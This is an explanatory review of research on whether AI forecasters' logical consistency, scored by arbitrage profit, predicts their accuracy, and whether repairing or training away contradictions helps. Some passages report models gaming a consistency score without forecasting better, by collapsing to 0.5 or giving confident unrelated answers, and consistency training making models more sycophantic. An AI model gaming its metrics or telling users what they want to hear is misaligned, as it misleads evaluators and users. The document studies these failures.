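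They started with Leela Chess Zero, an engine that plays better than any human and rates each position from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. On a board without pawns or castling, rotating or mirroring the position makes no difference to the game. Yet doing so changed Leela's rating by more than 0.1 in 6.1% of 200,000 positions. Letting the engine search eight times as many moves reduced its consistency failures by a factor of 3 to 6.6. Engines with different designs also differed in consistency, but Fluri and colleagues concluded that the more consistent engines weren't necessarily the stronger players.

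They then tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 380 forecasting questions, some about events as late as 2050. Some asked about an event and its opposite, or about the same event in different words. Others asked for quantities that can only rise or only fall, such as the number of people who will have climbed Mount Everest by a given year. The hardest group tested Bayes' rule, which links the probability of A given B to that of B given A.

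GPT-4 strongly violated the rule for opposites in 11% of pairs, compared with 53% for GPT-3.5. On Bayes' rule it did only slightly better than GPT-3.5, at 59% against 69%. When the researchers repeated identical questions, they found that randomness accounted for less than a fifth of the strong violations seen with reworded questions. They could not check whether GPT-4 was also the more accurate forecaster, because the outcomes were still unknown.

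### How to score a forecaster's contradictions

Paleka and colleagues added the missing outcomes. They used 242 questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold, and 1,000 more that a language model wrote from news articles. All of them resolved between May and August 2024, after the tested models' training data ended.

GPT-4o turned these questions into linked sets. For example, given one question about a US law and another about a Canadian policy, it could write a third about whether both would happen. Random pairings can be absurd, such as SpaceX's value if Sri Lanka's rice harvest grows. A model therefore rated how relevant the questions in each combination were to each other, and the researchers kept the 200 highest-rated of 2,000 combinations for each check. Another model call rejected sets whose detailed wording didn't match the intended relationship. Each forecaster then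 answered every question separately, in most cases for 5,000 linked sets.

To score the answers, Paleka and colleagues imagine a trader who bets against a logarithmic market maker, a program that changes its price as people trade with it. Moving the price of an event from $p$ to $p'$ earns the trader $\ln p'-\ln p$ if the event happens and $\ln(1-p')-\ln(1-p)$ if it doesn't. The score is the largest profit the trader can guarantee.

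Suppose a forecaster gives A a probability of $a$ and not-A a probability of $b$, and the trader moves the prices to $q$ and $1-q$. The trader earns $2\ln q-\ln[a(1-b)]$ if A happens and $2\ln(1-q)-\ln[(1-a)b]$ if it doesn't. Raising $q$ increases one profit and reduces the other, so the guaranteed profit is largest when the two are equal. Solving for $q$ gives

$$V(a,b)=-2\ln\!\left(\sqrt{a(1-b)}+\sqrt{(1-a)\,b}\right).$$

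When both answers are 0.6, the trader moves both prices to 0.5. The trader loses 0.182 on the event that happens and gains 0.223 on the one that doesn't, for a score of about 0.04. Answers of 0.5 and 0.6 score about 0.01, so doubling the excess over 1 quadruples the score. The formula also penalises contradictions more heavily near 0 and 1. Answers of 0.89 and 0.01 score 0.057, although their total is also 0.10 away from 1.

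The trader's profit is a difference between two sets of log scores, so it also equals the minimum amount by which correcting the contradiction would reduce total log loss. Paleka and colleagues count a set of answers as a failure if it scores 0.01 or more on this measure. By this standard, o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models at the time, failed on 58% of the opposite pairs from the forecasting sites.

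A second metric allows for sampling noise. Imagine a forecaster who simulates 400 possible futures afresh for each question and reports the share in which the event happens. The answers for A and not-A would rarely add up to exactly 1, even if the simulations were perfect. The metric therefore divides the gap by a measure of the noise to expect at those probabilities:

$$v(a,b)=\frac{|a+b-1|}{\sqrt{a(1-a)+b(1-b)+0.001}}.$$

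A pair fails if its score exceeds 0.129, which the noise alone would cause about 1% of the time. Answers of 0.5 and 0.6 score 0.143, so they fail narrowly, while 0.6 and 0.6 score 0.288. The figure of 400 only sets how strict the test is. Paleka and colleagues did not estimate how noisy each model really was.

### Which checks matched the Brier scores?

The table shows the correlation between each check's arbitrage score and the Brier score across forecasters. A positive correlation means that less consistent forecasters tended to be less accurate.

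| Check | Rule for the answers | Forecasting sites | News questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B if A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Double conditional | The same rule with three events | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| And | P(A and B) stays within the limits set by P(A) and P(B) | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | The same event has the same probability | 0.57 | 0.13 |
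| Consequence | If A implies B, P(A) is at most P(B) | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| And-or | P(A) + P(B) = P(A and B) + P(A or B) | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| But | P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B but not A) | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| Expected evidence | P(A) is the weighted average of P(A if B) and P(A if not B) | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| Or | P(A or B) stays within the limits set by P(A) and P(B) | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All checks combined | | 0.62 | 0.49 |

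With the metric that allows for noise, the combined correlations were higher, at 0.85 for the forecasting sites and 0.66 for the news questions.

Scores on the conditional checks correlated well with accuracy on both sets of questions, so the result is less likely to be luck. One reason may be that a forecaster can't pass these checks by giving cautious answers. A forecaster who always says 50% passes seven of the ten checks, but fails the two conditional checks and the "but" check, which had the three highest correlations with accuracy on the news questions.

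These correlations come from very few forecasters. Paleka and colleagues list fifteen, built from eight models by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, mostly by asking the same model with and without step-by-step reasoning. They excluded any with a Brier score worse than 0.25, the score for always answering 50%, which left at most fourteen. The exclusion was fair, because forecasters that are both very inaccurate and inconsistent would have inflated the correlation. Even if all fourteen were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.76 to 0.98 for the correlation of 0.92, and from about −0.75 to 0.21 for the correlation of −0.36. The negation check may therefore have no real relationship with accuracy on news questions.

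### Fifteen newer models

Andrews and Sarkar made a similar comparison in 2026 with fifteen models, including Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They ranked the models by arbitrage profit and by Brier score on the same questions about next-day stock returns. The correlation between the rankings was 0.91, so a model's two ranks typically differed by about two places.

Some of this relationship is automatic, because contradictions add error. The least coherent model had an average arbitrage profit of 0.199 on sets of fourteen forecasts, so contradictions alone added at least 0.003 to its Brier score. That is about a seventh of the gap between the best and worst Brier scores, 0.197 and 0.216. For a set of forecasts with a profit of 0.02, however, the guaranteed increase is at most 0.0004. The more coherent models must therefore differ in accuracy for other reasons. A model that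 miscounts past returns, for example, will tend to give contradictory and wrong answers.

Memorization could also produce the correlation. Several of the models were trained on data from after the test period, and a model that had memorized a stock's return would be both accurate and perfectly coherent. Brier scores close to 0.2 suggest little memorization, but a cleaner test would include only models whose training ended before August 2025.

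Arbitrage profit separated the models far more clearly than accuracy did. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between two models excluded zero in 101 of the 105 pairs for arbitrage profit, but in only 32 for the Brier score. This is because arbitrage profit, unlike the Brier score, doesn't depend on whether a stock happened to rise the next day. However, separating models more reliably doesn't show that arbitrage profit is a good measure of accuracy.

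The extra precision would be most useful for pairs of models that Brier scores could not separate. But for those pairs, the outcomes can't yet confirm that the more coherent model is more accurate. To find out, evaluators would have to use coherence to predict the order of accuracy, record that prediction, and wait for many more questions to resolve.

### What does FutureSearch measure?

FutureSearch's *The best forecasters agree with themselves* reports a similar result for nine AI agents that each researched 1,430 questions using a copy of the web saved before the outcomes. The rank correlation between consistency and accuracy was 0.85. Consistency separated 26 of the 36 pairs of agents, and Brier scores separated 22. FutureSearch builds AI forecasting systems and developed the consistency measure, so it has a commercial interest in the measure working.

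The measure is also quite different from an arbitrage profit. A reviewing model changes any of an agent's related forecasts that don't make sense together, and the score is how many percentage points it moves each forecast on average. Scores ranged from 0.96 for an agent built on Claude Opus 5, the most accurate of the nine agents, to 2.04 for one built on Claude Sonnet 5, the least accurate.

In an example from FutureSearch, an agent gives an 8% chance that Russia invades a European country other than Ukraine and a 7% chance that it invades Austria. These forecasts are coherent, but they imply that if Russia invades any other European country, there is at least an 87% chance that Austria is one of the countries it invades. A sensible reviewer would raise the first number a little and cut the second a lot.

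To make that correction, the reviewer has to know something about Russia and Austria. The score therefore reflects both any incoherence and the reviewer's opinion of the world. If the reviewer always changed a forecast to the best available probability, the size of the changes would measure the agent's error directly, and the correlation with accuracy would not be evidence about consistency. The real reviewer is less capable than that, but its changes improved the agents' average accuracy, so its opinions evidently contain useful information.

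FutureSearch could test how much this matters by giving the reviewer each forecast alone, without the related ones. If the size of the reviewer's changes still predicted accuracy equally well, the measure would mostly be a second opinion on each forecast. FutureSearch could also calculate the same agents' arbitrage profits on sets of questions with strict logical links, then compare how the two measures rank the agents.

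FutureSearch argues that purely logical checks reveal only very bad forecasters, because leading agents rarely fail them, but this is doubtful. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) tested a GPT-5.1 forecaster that searches for news and found an average squared error of 0.047 on pairs of opposite questions. If the error is the gap between 1 and the sum of a pair's probabilities, that gap was typically about 0.2. Logical checks had not become too easy for GPT-5.1, though newer agents may do better.

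### Does general ability explain the correlation?

A more capable model may be better at forecasting and better at avoiding contradictions, even if neither skill helps the other. Paleka and colleagues accept that this explains part of their result. They also correlated the forecasters' Brier scores with their error rates on MMLU, a general test of knowledge and reasoning. The correlation was 0.55 for questions from the forecasting sites and 0.38 for the news questions, both lower than the correlations for the combined consistency scores.

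This is some evidence against the simplest version of the explanation. If MMLU measured ability perfectly, and ability were the only link between consistency and accuracy, then in a linear model

$$r(\text{inconsistency, Brier})=r(\text{inconsistency, MMLU error})\times r(\text{MMLU error, Brier}).$$

No correlation can exceed 1, so inconsistency could not correlate with the Brier score more strongly than MMLU errors do. That limit would be 0.55 on the forecasting sites, but the combined consistency scores had correlations of 0.62 and 0.85 with the Brier score, depending on the metric.

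But with only fourteen forecasters, the confidence interval for the correlation of 0.55 runs from about 0.03 to 0.84, so the limit is very uncertain. MMLU is also an imperfect measure of forecasting ability, because a multiple-choice exam doesn't test whether a model can weigh uncertain evidence. A test closer to forecasting might correlate with Brier scores as strongly as consistency does.

FutureSearch's results suggest that large differences in ability explain much of the correlation between consistency and accuracy. Both of its rankings put Opus 5 first and Sonnet 5 last. The rank correlation is 0.85 across all nine agents, but 0.68 without these two. If the two rankings of the remaining seven were unrelated, a correlation at least this strong, positive or negative, would occur about one time in ten. Opus 5's position is also less certain than the others' because its training data runs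 up to May 2026, close to the dates of the questions. FutureSearch looked for signs that this data included the outcomes and found none.

To tell the explanations apart, researchers could measure each model's general ability, then test whether consistency still predicts accuracy after accounting for ability. They would need about thirty models to have an 80% chance of detecting a moderately strong remaining correlation of 0.5. None of the three comparisons included that many models.

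If general ability drives both consistency and accuracy, an unfamiliar model that scores well on consistency is still likely to forecast accurately. But an evaluator could learn the same thing from existing benchmarks, and would have no reason to expect that making a model more consistent would make it more accurate.

### Coherent people and coherent answers

Early studies of people found no reliable link between coherence and accuracy. Collins, Mandel and colleagues argue in *The Wisdom of the Coherent* that those studies had too few participants and that their measures of coherence and accuracy differed in how they treated opposing errors. Later research found that superforecasters are more coherent than other forecasters.

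If coherent judges are more accurate, giving their answers more weight should improve a group's forecast. Wang, Kulkarni, Poor and Osherson tried this in *Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment* (2011), using nearly half a million estimates on the 2008 US presidential election from about 16,000 people. They gave more weight to judges who seemed more credible, treating incoherence as a sign of low credibility. This made the group's forecasts more accurate than removing the contradictions without weighting.

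Karvetski and colleagues reported smaller experiments in *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts* (2013). Fifty-eight students gave probabilities for linked statements on 60 topics, such as that Neil Armstrong was the first person on the moon, that Buzz Aldrin was, and that one of the two was. The probability of the last statement should equal the sum of the other two probabilities. The researchers adjusted each student's answers to make them coherent, then averaged them across students, giving more weight to those that had needed less adjustment. This improved accuracy by up to 30% over a simple average.

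Collins and colleagues reanalysed these data to measure the effect of the weights alone. They first made everyone's answers coherent, so that removing contradictions could not account for any improvement. They then weighted each student by the coherence of their original answers on the topic in question, which reduced the average error by up to 21%.

Weighting the same students by their coherence on the other 59 topics helped much less. It gave small, uneven improvements when the linked statements were far apart in the questionnaire, and almost none when they came one after another. If general ability were the main reason coherent answers were more accurate, a student's coherence on other topics should have helped more. Coherence seems to have mostly reflected whether a student knew the answer to a particular question. Someone who knows that Armstrong was first will give matching answers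 even an hour apart, while someone who is guessing may not remember the earlier guess.

This may also explain why weighting worked better when the statements were far apart. Students who saw them together could make the numbers add up without knowing anything about the moon landing. An AI model that answers in separate sessions is in a similar position to the students who saw the statements far apart, so evaluators have a reason to keep linked questions apart.

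These results don't rule out general ability as the explanation for any link between consistency and accuracy in AI models. The students probably differed much less in ability than a small open model and Claude Opus 5 do. The questions also concerned settled facts, where an expert can correctly answer 0 or 1 every time. For a future event, even the best forecaster may have to say 0.6, and has to remember or recalculate that number to stay coherent.

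When a task consists of applying the rules of probability, coherence and accuracy are almost the same skill. Collins and colleagues also analysed experiments in which 2,858 people used Bayes' theorem to work out the species of fictional turtles from their genes. Weighting answers by coherence reduced the average error by up to 38%, and coherence on one part of the task helped predict accuracy on the other. Forecasting an election involves some of this reasoning, but it also requires knowledge of politics, which the rules of probability don't provide.

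### Models, versions and single forecasts

An evaluator might use a consistency score to choose between models, to decide whether a change has improved a model, or to judge whether a single forecast is trustworthy. Nearly all the evidence about AI concerns choosing between models.

Versions of one model usually have similar general ability, so if consistency and accuracy are correlated only because both depend on ability, the correlation may disappear when a developer compares those versions. Yuan and colleagues tried several ways of adjusting their GPT-5.1 forecaster's answers, and choosing between two of them by consistency would have meant picking the less accurate one. Asking a language model to reconcile related forecasts removed every measured contradiction but made the Brier score 4% worse. Averaging ten runs left more than half of the violations of the rules for sums but improved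 the Brier score by almost 7%.

The choice of checks can also determine which version of a forecaster looks better. Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4 to work out the opposite of each question and answer both together. Strong violations fell from 11% to 3% on opposite pairs, but rose from 13% to 17% on reworded questions and from 59% to 69% on Bayes' rule. Paleka and colleagues found something similar with ArbitrageForecaster, which became more consistent on the rules it targeted but did not reliably become more accurate or more consistent on other rules. They warn that a model trained on a consistency score could learn to raise the score without forecasting better.

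Some of FutureSearch's nine agents use the same model with different settings or software, so its comparison partly tests whether consistency scores can rank versions of one forecaster by accuracy. However, there are too few such pairs to draw a conclusion.

A correlation between models' average consistency and average accuracy is little help in judging a single forecast. Even if more consistent models are more accurate overall, a given model may not be less accurate on the questions where it contradicts itself. The experiments with students come closest to testing whether it is, because they compared different people's answers to the same question.

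An evaluator could run the test on one AI model by sorting its resolved forecasts by how much the related answers conflicted, then comparing the Brier scores. The evaluator would have to compare questions with similar probabilities, because even a perfect forecast has an expected Brier score of 0.25 when the probability is 0.5, but only 0.0475 when it is 0.05. If the model contradicts itself more on uncertain questions, its conflicting answers will have worse Brier scores even if it reasons about those questions just as well.

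### Questions about the next decade

Evaluators most need a substitute for outcomes on the longest-range questions, but the evidence that consistency predicts accuracy comes from short-range ones. Andrews and Sarkar scored forecasts for the next trading day, and FutureSearch's questions resolved within weeks or months. Evaluators can't test long-range forecasting by asking about the past decade, because current models were trained on text about it.

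FutureSearch argues that its measure should still work, since the calculation is the same for a 30-year question as for a 30-day one. This shows only that an evaluator can calculate the score. A better argument is that forecasts can be consistent but wrong only if they are all wrong in a coordinated way, which FutureSearch thinks is hard when each forecast is reasonable by itself.

A forecaster can easily be consistent but wrong on long-range questions, because one mistaken assumption can affect every answer. Suppose one forecaster expects an industry to grow by 10% a year and another expects 25%. Their forecasts of its size one month ahead differ by only about 1%. Ten years ahead, the first expects it to be 2.6 times as large as today and the second 9.3 times. Each can give consistent answers about the industry's sales, jobs and electricity use, but at least one will be badly wrong about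 all of them. Consistency may therefore become a weaker guide to accuracy as the horizon grows, even if models contradict themselves no more often.

Part of the relationship may survive, because a model that misreads questions or loses track of conditions will probably do so whatever the date, and consistency checks can reveal such mistakes. But a model can pass those checks even if its assumption about growth is wrong.

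Paleka and colleagues have prepared a longer-term test, with 3,000 sets of linked questions built from 900 questions that resolve by the end of 2028. The questions are dated October 2024, so once they resolve, researchers can use forecasts from models of that period to check whether consistency predicted accuracy more than three years ahead.

Without waiting for outcomes, evaluators can check whether models rank in the same order on consistency at different horizons. Andrews and Sarkar asked only GPT-OSS-120B about returns two, five and ten years ahead, and say that their ranking of the fifteen models might change under other conditions. If all fifteen were asked the long-range questions and their order turned out to be very different, an evaluator could not rely on the next-day correlation of 0.91 to interpret the long-range scores.

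## Does removing incoherence make forecasts better?

Researchers can test whether contradictions make forecasts worse by removing them from a forecaster's answers and comparing the Brier scores before and after. This is a more direct test than a correlation between consistency and accuracy, which can't show whether the contradictions are responsible. In most of these tests accuracy improves slightly, but some repairs reduce it, and some training runs produce answers that are coherent but useless as forecasts.

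### A program that arbitrages a forecaster's own answers

Paleka and colleagues built ArbitrageForecaster, a program that corrects another forecaster's answers. Given a question, it writes one or more logically related questions and asks the underlying forecaster each one. It then finds the coherent probabilities that would earn a trader the largest guaranteed profit against those answers. It returns the coherent probability for the original question and discards the others.

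Suppose the related question is the opposite of the original, and the forecaster gives A a probability of $a$ and not-A a probability of $b$. The corrected probability of A, $q$, satisfies

$$\frac{q}{1-q}=\sqrt{\frac{a}{1-a}\cdot\frac{1-b}{b}}.$$

The program takes the geometric mean of two odds for A, one from the direct answer and one implied by the answer about not-A. If the forecaster gives A a probability of 0.2 and not-A 0.4, the second answer implies 0.6 for A, and the program returns a probability of 0.38.

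The corrected answers can still contradict each other. Suppose a forecaster gives 0.5 to a question, 0.6 to a rewording of it and 0.7 to a rewording of the rewording. The program uses the second answer to correct the first to about 0.55, but uses the third to correct the second to about 0.65. Repeating the procedure on the corrected answers narrows the gap, but each round multiplies the number of calls to a language model. With all ten of Paleka and colleagues' checks, one round takes 49 calls per question. Four rounds would take almost six million calls and cost about $2,500 per question, even with the cheap model GPT-4o-mini. Paleka and colleagues therefore based their corrections on only three of the checks.

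The table shows their results for GPT-4o-mini on the news questions after four rounds. Lower is better in every column.

| Check used for the repair | Arbitrage score on opposite pairs | Average arbitrage score on all ten checks | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.036 | 0.030 | 0.185 |
| Opposites | 0.004 | 0.046 | 0.201 |
| Rewordings | 0.024 | 0.026 | 0.175 |
| Opposites and rewordings | 0.003 | 0.031 | 0.202 |
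| Expected evidence | 0.025 | 0.017 | 0.173 |

Each repair made the answers more consistent on the check it used, but repairing opposites made them less consistent on other checks. The inconsistency score rose from 0.062 to 0.131 on the conditional check and from 0.006 to 0.035 on the "and" check. Two of the repairs improved accuracy and the other two worsened it, so Paleka and colleagues conclude that the method does not reliably improve forecasts.

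The most accurate version used the expected evidence check. To correct a forecast of A, the model also estimates how likely another event B is, and how likely A is if B happens and if it doesn't. This may help because the model has to consider relevant information, whether or not its answers were contradictory. Paleka and colleagues suggest comparing this version with a model that thinks through the same related questions before answering.

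### Why a guaranteed improvement can fail to appear

Replacing incoherent forecasts with the nearest coherent ones improves the total Brier score for the whole group of related questions, whatever the outcome. Paleka and colleagues, however, scored only the original question in each group. In the example of 0.2 for A and 0.4 for not-A, suppose A does not happen. The correction raises the squared error of the first answer from 0.04 to 0.144 and lowers that of the second from 0.36 to 0.144. The total error falls from 0.40 to 0.29, but the score for the first answer alone gets worse.

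For the scored question, a repair of this kind amounts to averaging two estimates of the same probability. Let $e_1$ be the error of the direct answer and $e_2$ the error of the answer implied by the related question. With a simple average and unrelated errors, the expected squared error after the repair is

$$\frac{E[e_1^2]+E[e_2^2]}{4},$$

which is lower than $E[e_1^2]$ unless the second answer's expected squared error is more than three times the first's. If the two answers share some of their errors, the repair can do harm below that threshold, but only when the second answer is the worse of the two.

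This may explain the pattern in the table. A rewording is about as easy to answer as the original, so averaging the two should help. GPT-4o-mini may have answered the opposite questions much less accurately, in which case the repair averaged less accurate answers with more accurate ones. Paleka and colleagues could check this by scoring the answers to the opposite questions too.

The correction method may also matter. ArbitrageForecaster chooses the coherent probabilities that are guaranteed to improve log loss, but these can have a worse Brier score than the original answers even when the evaluator scores the whole group.

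### Scoring every question in the group

Kotawala's experiment is closer to the theorem because it scores whole groups and uses the squared distance that matches the Brier score. It took the randomly assembled combinations of four models' answers and replaced each with the nearest coherent one.

| How the questions were related | Brier score before | Brier score after |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite | 0.2301 | 0.2165 |
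| Two events, and whether both happen | 0.2186 | 0.2110 |
| Exactly one of several outcomes can happen | 0.1864 | 0.1817 |
| Two events, and whether at least one happens | 0.2557 | 0.2584 |

The first three improvements were highly significant. On the "or" questions in the last row, the score got worse, rising by 0.0027, although Kotawala calls this a borderline gain in one passage. The rise was not statistically significant (p = 0.07), but it could not have happened even by chance if all the recorded outcomes had obeyed the rule for "or". Kotawala therefore attributes it to a small number of groups whose recorded outcomes broke the rule.

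If an outcome is recorded wrongly, removing incoherence can increase the measured error. Suppose the forecasts are 0.1 for A, 0.1 for B and 0.5 for "A or B". The last can't exceed the sum of the first two, and the nearest coherent forecasts are 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4. If neither event happens, this correction reduces the total squared error from 0.27 to 0.24. But if someone wrongly records "A or B" as having happened, it raises the total from 0.27 to 0.44. That loss of 0.17 is larger than the combined guaranteed gains from five correctly recorded groups, at 0.03 each.

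Most of the benefit came from a minority of the forecasts. When Kotawala sorted 1,770 combinations by the size of their contradictions, the Brier score improved by 0.054 in the most incoherent quarter and 0.012 in the next, but did not measurably improve in the more coherent half. Some of this pattern is automatic because the guaranteed improvement depends on the square of the distance to the nearest coherent forecasts. A group of stronger models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, still improved by 0.012 on questions with several possible outcomes.

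Kotawala also compared ways of correcting the four models' separate answers to Paleka and colleagues' questions. Making the answers coherent reduced the average Brier score by 5.5%. Platt scaling, which uses past outcomes to correct a forecaster's habitual over- or underconfidence, reduced it by 15.9%, and using both reduced it by 17.4%. Contradictions therefore accounted for only a small part of the error that the evaluator could correct.

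Asking for all the related probabilities in one prompt reduced the Brier score by 30.2%. A joint prompt also gives the model more information about what the evaluator is asking, so greater coherence may not account for the whole gain.

### Repairs that use common sense

A purely logical repair can use only the forecaster's numbers and the rules that connect them. The reviewing model that FutureSearch used to measure consistency can also use information about the world. Its corrections improved the Brier scores of all nine agents.

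The gains ranged from 0.0003 for the agent built on Claude Opus 5 to 0.0031 for the one built on Claude Sonnet 5. They were statistically significant for four agents, one built on Sonnet 5, one on GPT-5.6 Sol and two on GPT-5.5. The gains are small, but 0.003 is about the gap between second and fourth place in FutureSearch's ranking. The average gain was 0.0048 on the forecasts that the reviewer changed. All nine agents answered the same questions, so their gains are not independent pieces of evidence.

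The less consistent agents gained more, with a rank correlation of about 0.8 between how far the reviewer moved an agent's forecasts and how much its accuracy improved. FutureSearch takes this to mean that inconsistent agents have more error that a repair can remove. I think it is about as plausible that the least consistent agents gained more because they were also among the least accurate, and a weak forecaster has more to gain from any competent second opinion. If the reviewer improved accuracy just as much when it saw each forecast alone, removing contradictions would not explain the gain.

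### The case for training on consistency

All of these repairs leave the model unchanged, so its forecasts will contradict each other again on the next set of questions. Developers could instead train the model to make consistent forecasts.

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many faults in language models go uncorrected because developers score each answer separately. An evaluator may find nothing wrong with either of two answers until they appear side by side. Pres and colleagues would therefore add a score for groups of related answers to the usual training objective:

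$$\max_\theta\ \Big[\mathcal{L}(\theta)+\lambda\,E[\phi]\Big].$$

$\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $\mathcal{L}$ is the ordinary objective, $\phi$ measures how consistent a group of answers is, and $\lambda$ sets how much consistency counts. They argue that judging whether two answers agree is often easier than producing the right answer, so developers can check consistency on a large scale with another language model as the judge.

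The arbitrage profit, which Andrews proposes as a penalty, covers every rule of probability at once. If the profit is zero for a set of answers, no other test of those answers can find a contradiction.

Neither paper recommends training on consistency alone. Andrews points out that a coherent model's probabilities could still be terrible. Pres and colleagues warn that a model might learn to avoid contradictions by giving overcautious answers, and that requiring consistency could make it too rigid where context should affect the answer. They also cite experiments by Africa and Mani in which consistency training made models more sycophantic, or inclined to tell users what they want to hear.

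### What happened when a researcher tried it

Dragonevskiy trained the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B on yes-or-no questions about facts, with and without a penalty for arbitrage profit. The penalty applied when the probabilities of a claim and its negation did not add up to 1, and when the model answered the same claim differently in Russian and English. Dragonevskiy then tested the model on new claims and on reasoning questions that required combining several comparisons.

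| Training | Median profit on claims and their negations | Facts correct | Reasoning questions correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.237 | 55% | 72% |
| Facts only | 0.331 | 86% | 95% |
| Facts and arbitrage penalty | 0.003 | 79% | 70% |
| Facts, arbitrage penalty and Brier penalty | 0.0015 | 85% | 91% |

Training on facts alone made the model much more accurate but somewhat less consistent. An evaluator who judged that change by consistency would have rejected it.

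Adding the arbitrage penalty almost eliminated the contradictions on negations, but in two of the four runs, accuracy on the reasoning questions fell to chance. Dragonevskiy found that runs could fail in two ways. The model either gave every claim a probability of 0.5 or gave confident answers that agreed with each other but were mostly unrelated to the truth. Both avoid the penalty, which depends only on how consistent the answers are with each other.

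In the next experiment, Dragonevskiy added a Brier penalty, which penalizes squared error, on claims whose truth was known. Eight of ten runs now met the standard for stability, one narrowly missed it and one clearly failed. The Brier penalty may not explain all of the improvement, because Dragonevskiy had also reduced the weight on the arbitrage penalty and begun saving the best version from each run. The lower weight is an unlikely explanation, since four further runs with the original weight also did well. But every run in this experiment saved the best version, so that change may explain part of the improvement.

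Becoming more coherent did not clearly make the model more accurate. It got 84.8% of facts right, compared with 83.2% for ten runs trained on facts alone, a difference well within the variation between runs. In another small model, Phi-3.5-mini, accuracy rose from 77.6% to 82.2%. But the runs with the arbitrage penalty also had the Brier penalty, which the comparison runs lacked, so extra training on the correct answers could explain the improvement.

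In a separate test, the arbitrage penalty did reduce contradictions. With only the Brier penalty, the average arbitrage profit between Russian and English answers was 0.137, no better than the 0.116 from training on facts alone. Adding the arbitrage penalty lowered it to 0.041.

The method was less stable on the larger Qwen2.5-7B. One of four runs fell to 51% accuracy on facts, close to guessing, and another narrowly missed the stability standard. Dragonevskiy then tried a weaker arbitrage penalty in two runs and a stronger Brier penalty in two others. All four remained accurate, but two runs per setting are too few to show that either change fixes the instability.

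Dragonevskiy also tried correcting the untrained 1.5-billion-parameter model's answers directly. Accuracy rose from 52.7% to 61.2% on claims and their negations, but fell from 50.0% to 46.8% where the correction made two versions of the same claim agree. The fall is compatible with the theorem because the theorem concerns the Brier score, while accuracy here is the share of answers on the right side of 0.5. If a model gives a false claim 0.9 in one language and 0.3 in the other, changing both to 0.6 lowers the total squared error from 0.90 to 0.72 but makes the right answer wrong.

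All these experiments used factual questions with known answers. A developer who trains a model to forecast events in 2035 has no outcomes yet with which to calculate a Brier penalty, and would have to rely on shorter-range questions to keep the model's answers informative.

### Does a consistency score still work after training on it?

Suppose a strong model and a weak one each make two kinds of error, one that consistency checks can detect and one that they can't. Each kind adds 0.0025 to the strong model's expected Brier score and 0.0225 to the weak model's. A consistency score ranks the two correctly. If both developers then train away the detectable error, both models become more accurate and get perfect consistency scores. The scores then no longer distinguish the models, even though the weak model's remaining error still adds nine times as much to its expected Brier score as the strong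 model's does.

Training on a test can therefore make the test useless even when it improves every model. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop working once people optimize for it. The result is worse when training raises a model's score without making it more accurate, as happened in Dragonevskiy's failed runs. ArbitrageForecaster has a similar problem, although it involves no training. An evaluator who judged its versions only on opposite pairs would prefer the two least accurate ones.

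One reply is that evaluators can use checks that the developer did not train on. Paleka and colleagues expect that a model can't easily pass a wide variety of checks without a consistent picture of the world. Their results offer some support. Ranking the five versions of GPT-4o-mini by their average score on all ten checks gives almost the same order as ranking them by Brier score. Only the two worst switch places, and their Brier scores differ by 0.001. Seven of the ten checks were not used in any of the repairs. But five versions of one model are too few to establish a rule.

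Dragonevskiy's results suggest that just rewording a test can reveal contradictions that the old wording misses. After training, Phi-3.5-mini's median profit on claims and their negations was 0.0000076 with the wording used in training and 0.0052 with a new way of saying "not". That was still far below the 0.126 for the version without the penalties, so most of the improvement carried over. But a test with the old wording would have understated the remaining contradictions by a factor of almost 700.

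Evaluators could also search for each model's weak points. Paleka and colleagues suggest using an adversarial agent to write checks the forecaster is likely to fail, and Andrews suggests that a second model could propose new problems based on earlier results. Dragonevskiy tested a simple version in which a small network divided its stake between four bets that could guarantee a profit and four decoys that could not. The network learned to put about 75% of its stake on the genuine bets, up from 50%, without labels identifying them. Those bets came from fixed templates, and finding contradictions in ordinary text would be harder.

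An adversary that writes its own questions may produce pairs that only seem related, so someone has to check each pair before counting a failure. To compare models fairly, the evaluator also has to give every model the same final set of questions. Otherwise, a model could get a worse score just because its adversary was better.

New checks are informative only while models still fail some of them. If a developer trains a model against the same adversary that generates the checks, the model will have trained on similar ones, so the evaluator would need to keep the method of writing them private or change it regularly. If training made a model coherent on every possible check, it would score the same as any other coherent model, including one whose forecasts for the next decade are wrong.

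Researchers could measure how well consistency checks still predict accuracy after developers begin training on consistency. They could train several versions of a forecaster with different weights on consistency, then test them all with fresh checks on questions that later resolve. If the versions that scored better on those checks also had better Brier scores, evaluators would have reason to keep using fresh checks on forecasters trained this way.
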